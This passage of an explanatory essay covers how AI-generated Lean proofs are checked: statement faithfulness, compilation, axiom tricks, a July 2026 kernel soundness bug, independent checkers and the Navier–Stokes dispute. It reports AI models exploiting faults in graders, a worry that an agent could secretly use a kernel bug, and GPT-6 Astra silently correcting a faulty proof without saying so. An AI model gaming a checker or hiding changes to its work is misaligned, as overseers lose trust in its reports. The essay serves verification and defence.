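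The same care applies to OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so a single exception disproves it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one exception. Readers have to rely on the prose of the six accompanying papers for their further claim that there are infinitely many.

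### Statements that run to thousands of lines

A short formal statement is easy to compare with the claim it is meant to express. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anyone who can read that line can rely on the kernel to check the other 13 million lines, which takes only computer time. A long statement takes up the time of the few people able to judge it.

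Some famous statements are very long when formalized because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts they need. One proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Those lines matter even without a proof, because they determine what the formal statement means.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is even harder to read. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. In autumn 2026 the company Axiom announced a formally verified proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines that contain the relevant definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He writes that the fact that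 Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence helps rule out some mistakes. If a wrong definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were so loose that many other groups fitted it, the theorem would stay true and become easier to prove, much as with the altered Goldbach conjecture. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines because the proof would not reveal that second kind of mistake.

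Mathematicians can learn fairly quickly to check AI formalizations in their own fields, where they know exactly what their theorems are supposed to say. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, but says about ten hours of class time were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He adds that more than a dozen people in his community have verified papers this way.

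### Does the code compile, and what does it assume?

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process it from beginning to end without an error. Buzzard downloaded the code for the Fermat proof, isolated it in case it deleted his files, and ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

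Code that compiles today may also fail after the next update. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, although their mathematics was correct, and small repairs fixed both without changing a theorem. Answering the first question led the site to correct thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files proved, even though six kernels accepted all 26 files.

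The third question is whether the code really proves the theorem as stated. An author can make a theorem compile by assuming it:

```
axiom trust_me : FermatRight
theorem fermat : FermatRight := trust_me
#print axioms fermat
```

Lean accepts the second line because the first declares the theorem to be an axiom. The third line exposes the trick by listing every axiom the proof depends on. A genuine proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms, such as the one that lets a mathematician choose an element from any nonempty collection. The same command also detects "sorry", which Lean users write where a proof is still missing, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains.

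Code can mislead in subtler ways, for example by changing the meaning of a symbol. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends treating any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and testing it with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that its statement matches the trusted one, including every definition it depends on, and has several kernels check the proof. It also rejects any proof that uses an axiom the person running the test has not allowed.

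Comparator compares one formal statement with another, so it can't detect when both are weaker than the paper's claim. OpenAI's code for the Lech paper is in a folder of comparator challenges, but it states only the corollary.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. This seemed unlikely until July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if one starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd, the sequence always reaches 1. Kumar's proof was wrong, but it contained no gaps or extra axioms, and the kernel accepted it.

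de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how. Some data types contain themselves inside another type, as when a tree has a list of smaller trees as its branches. To handle these, the kernel generates a simplified auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter dropped out of the simplified version and the kernel never checked it. By putting invalid material there, an author could prove a contradiction, and in logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example and reported it on July 28. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

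Kumar's proof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof software for decades, took this as evidence against double checking. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

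But nanoda did check the parameter that the kernel neglected. It had a separate fault, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof got through because it happened to exploit both faults, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Soon afterwards, a cybersecurity AI from OpenAI found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Researchers were looking for these mistakes, so Paulson could still say that no second checker had exposed a false theorem in normal use. But the results do show that a second checker can catch mistakes that the first misses.

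A second checker adds more assurance when its author built it differently from the first. If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming slips like the one in July, but it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which practically all mathematicians believe. It also depends on the official kernel having checked it correctly. The compiler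 that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs, so Breitner made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche within weeks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people had worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit a kernel bug because that would be easier than finding a proof. Breitner hasn't seen any agent try this without being told to. The worry was reasonable, given how often models have exploited faults in other graders, but a false proof would now have to get past several differently built checkers at once. If a theorem has passed all of them, any error is far more likely to come from misreading its statement than from the checking.

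Size may become a problem, though. Con-leche can check Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds, but de Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current method, exporting a whole project to outside checkers, won't work at that scale, and his team is developing one that rechecks only what has changed.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

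The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published both a prose paper and a Lean proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the prose is correct. An AI formalizing a paper revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process compares the code's reasoning with the paper's. If the paper contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from the paper's reasoning.

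They demonstrate this with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without noting the change, and returned a valid proof. A person who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

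They then found mismatches in OpenAI's own work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper sums a series whose terms shrink with the third power of frequency. The code uses a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument to limit the effect of pressure and gets a different bound.

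Neither mismatch affects the theorem. The functions in the lemma have infinitely many derivatives, so the Lean proof can use one more. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the prose is right, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The formal proof therefore answers whether a forced flow can blow up. It also counts fully as evidence of what AI can do, because it is valid whether or not it follows the paper.

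The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the paper's methods. If a researcher applies the lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives, the Lean theorem doesn't cover that case, so the new result depends on a prose argument that no computer has checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others, which is sensible, especially when one company's papers cite each other.

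They also argue that no program could translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. An expert can still compare one paper with its code, lemma by lemma, though Bastounis and colleagues found that work delicate and very slow.

### What a kernel can't check

A kernel checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by the same rules it would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People have to decide whether a theorem matters, and they may need to understand the proof first. Mathematicians also need to understand a proof to build on its ideas, which is one reason Aaronson wants to keep human understanding central to mathematics. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and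 formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has worked through the argument himself. His complaint is about what he has learned and doesn't cast doubt on the proof.

Friedman also objects that all 722 papers name "OpenAI" as their only author, which conceals the role of the mathematicians it employs. Checking the proofs in Lean can't show how much those mathematicians contributed, because a proof is valid regardless of who wrote it or how many hints the model received.

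Lean users can also prove things outside pure mathematics, such as that a program behaves as intended, but stating the right claim is difficult there too. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, but formally requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a kernel would accept a proof that it does. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

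Sorting is easy to specify completely, but nobody has written a formal statement of what makes a floor plan pleasant to live in or a research report worth reading. Without one, a proof checker has nothing to check. When Epoch AI wanted to know whether models could pick out the important findings in its research, its staff had to read what the models wrote.
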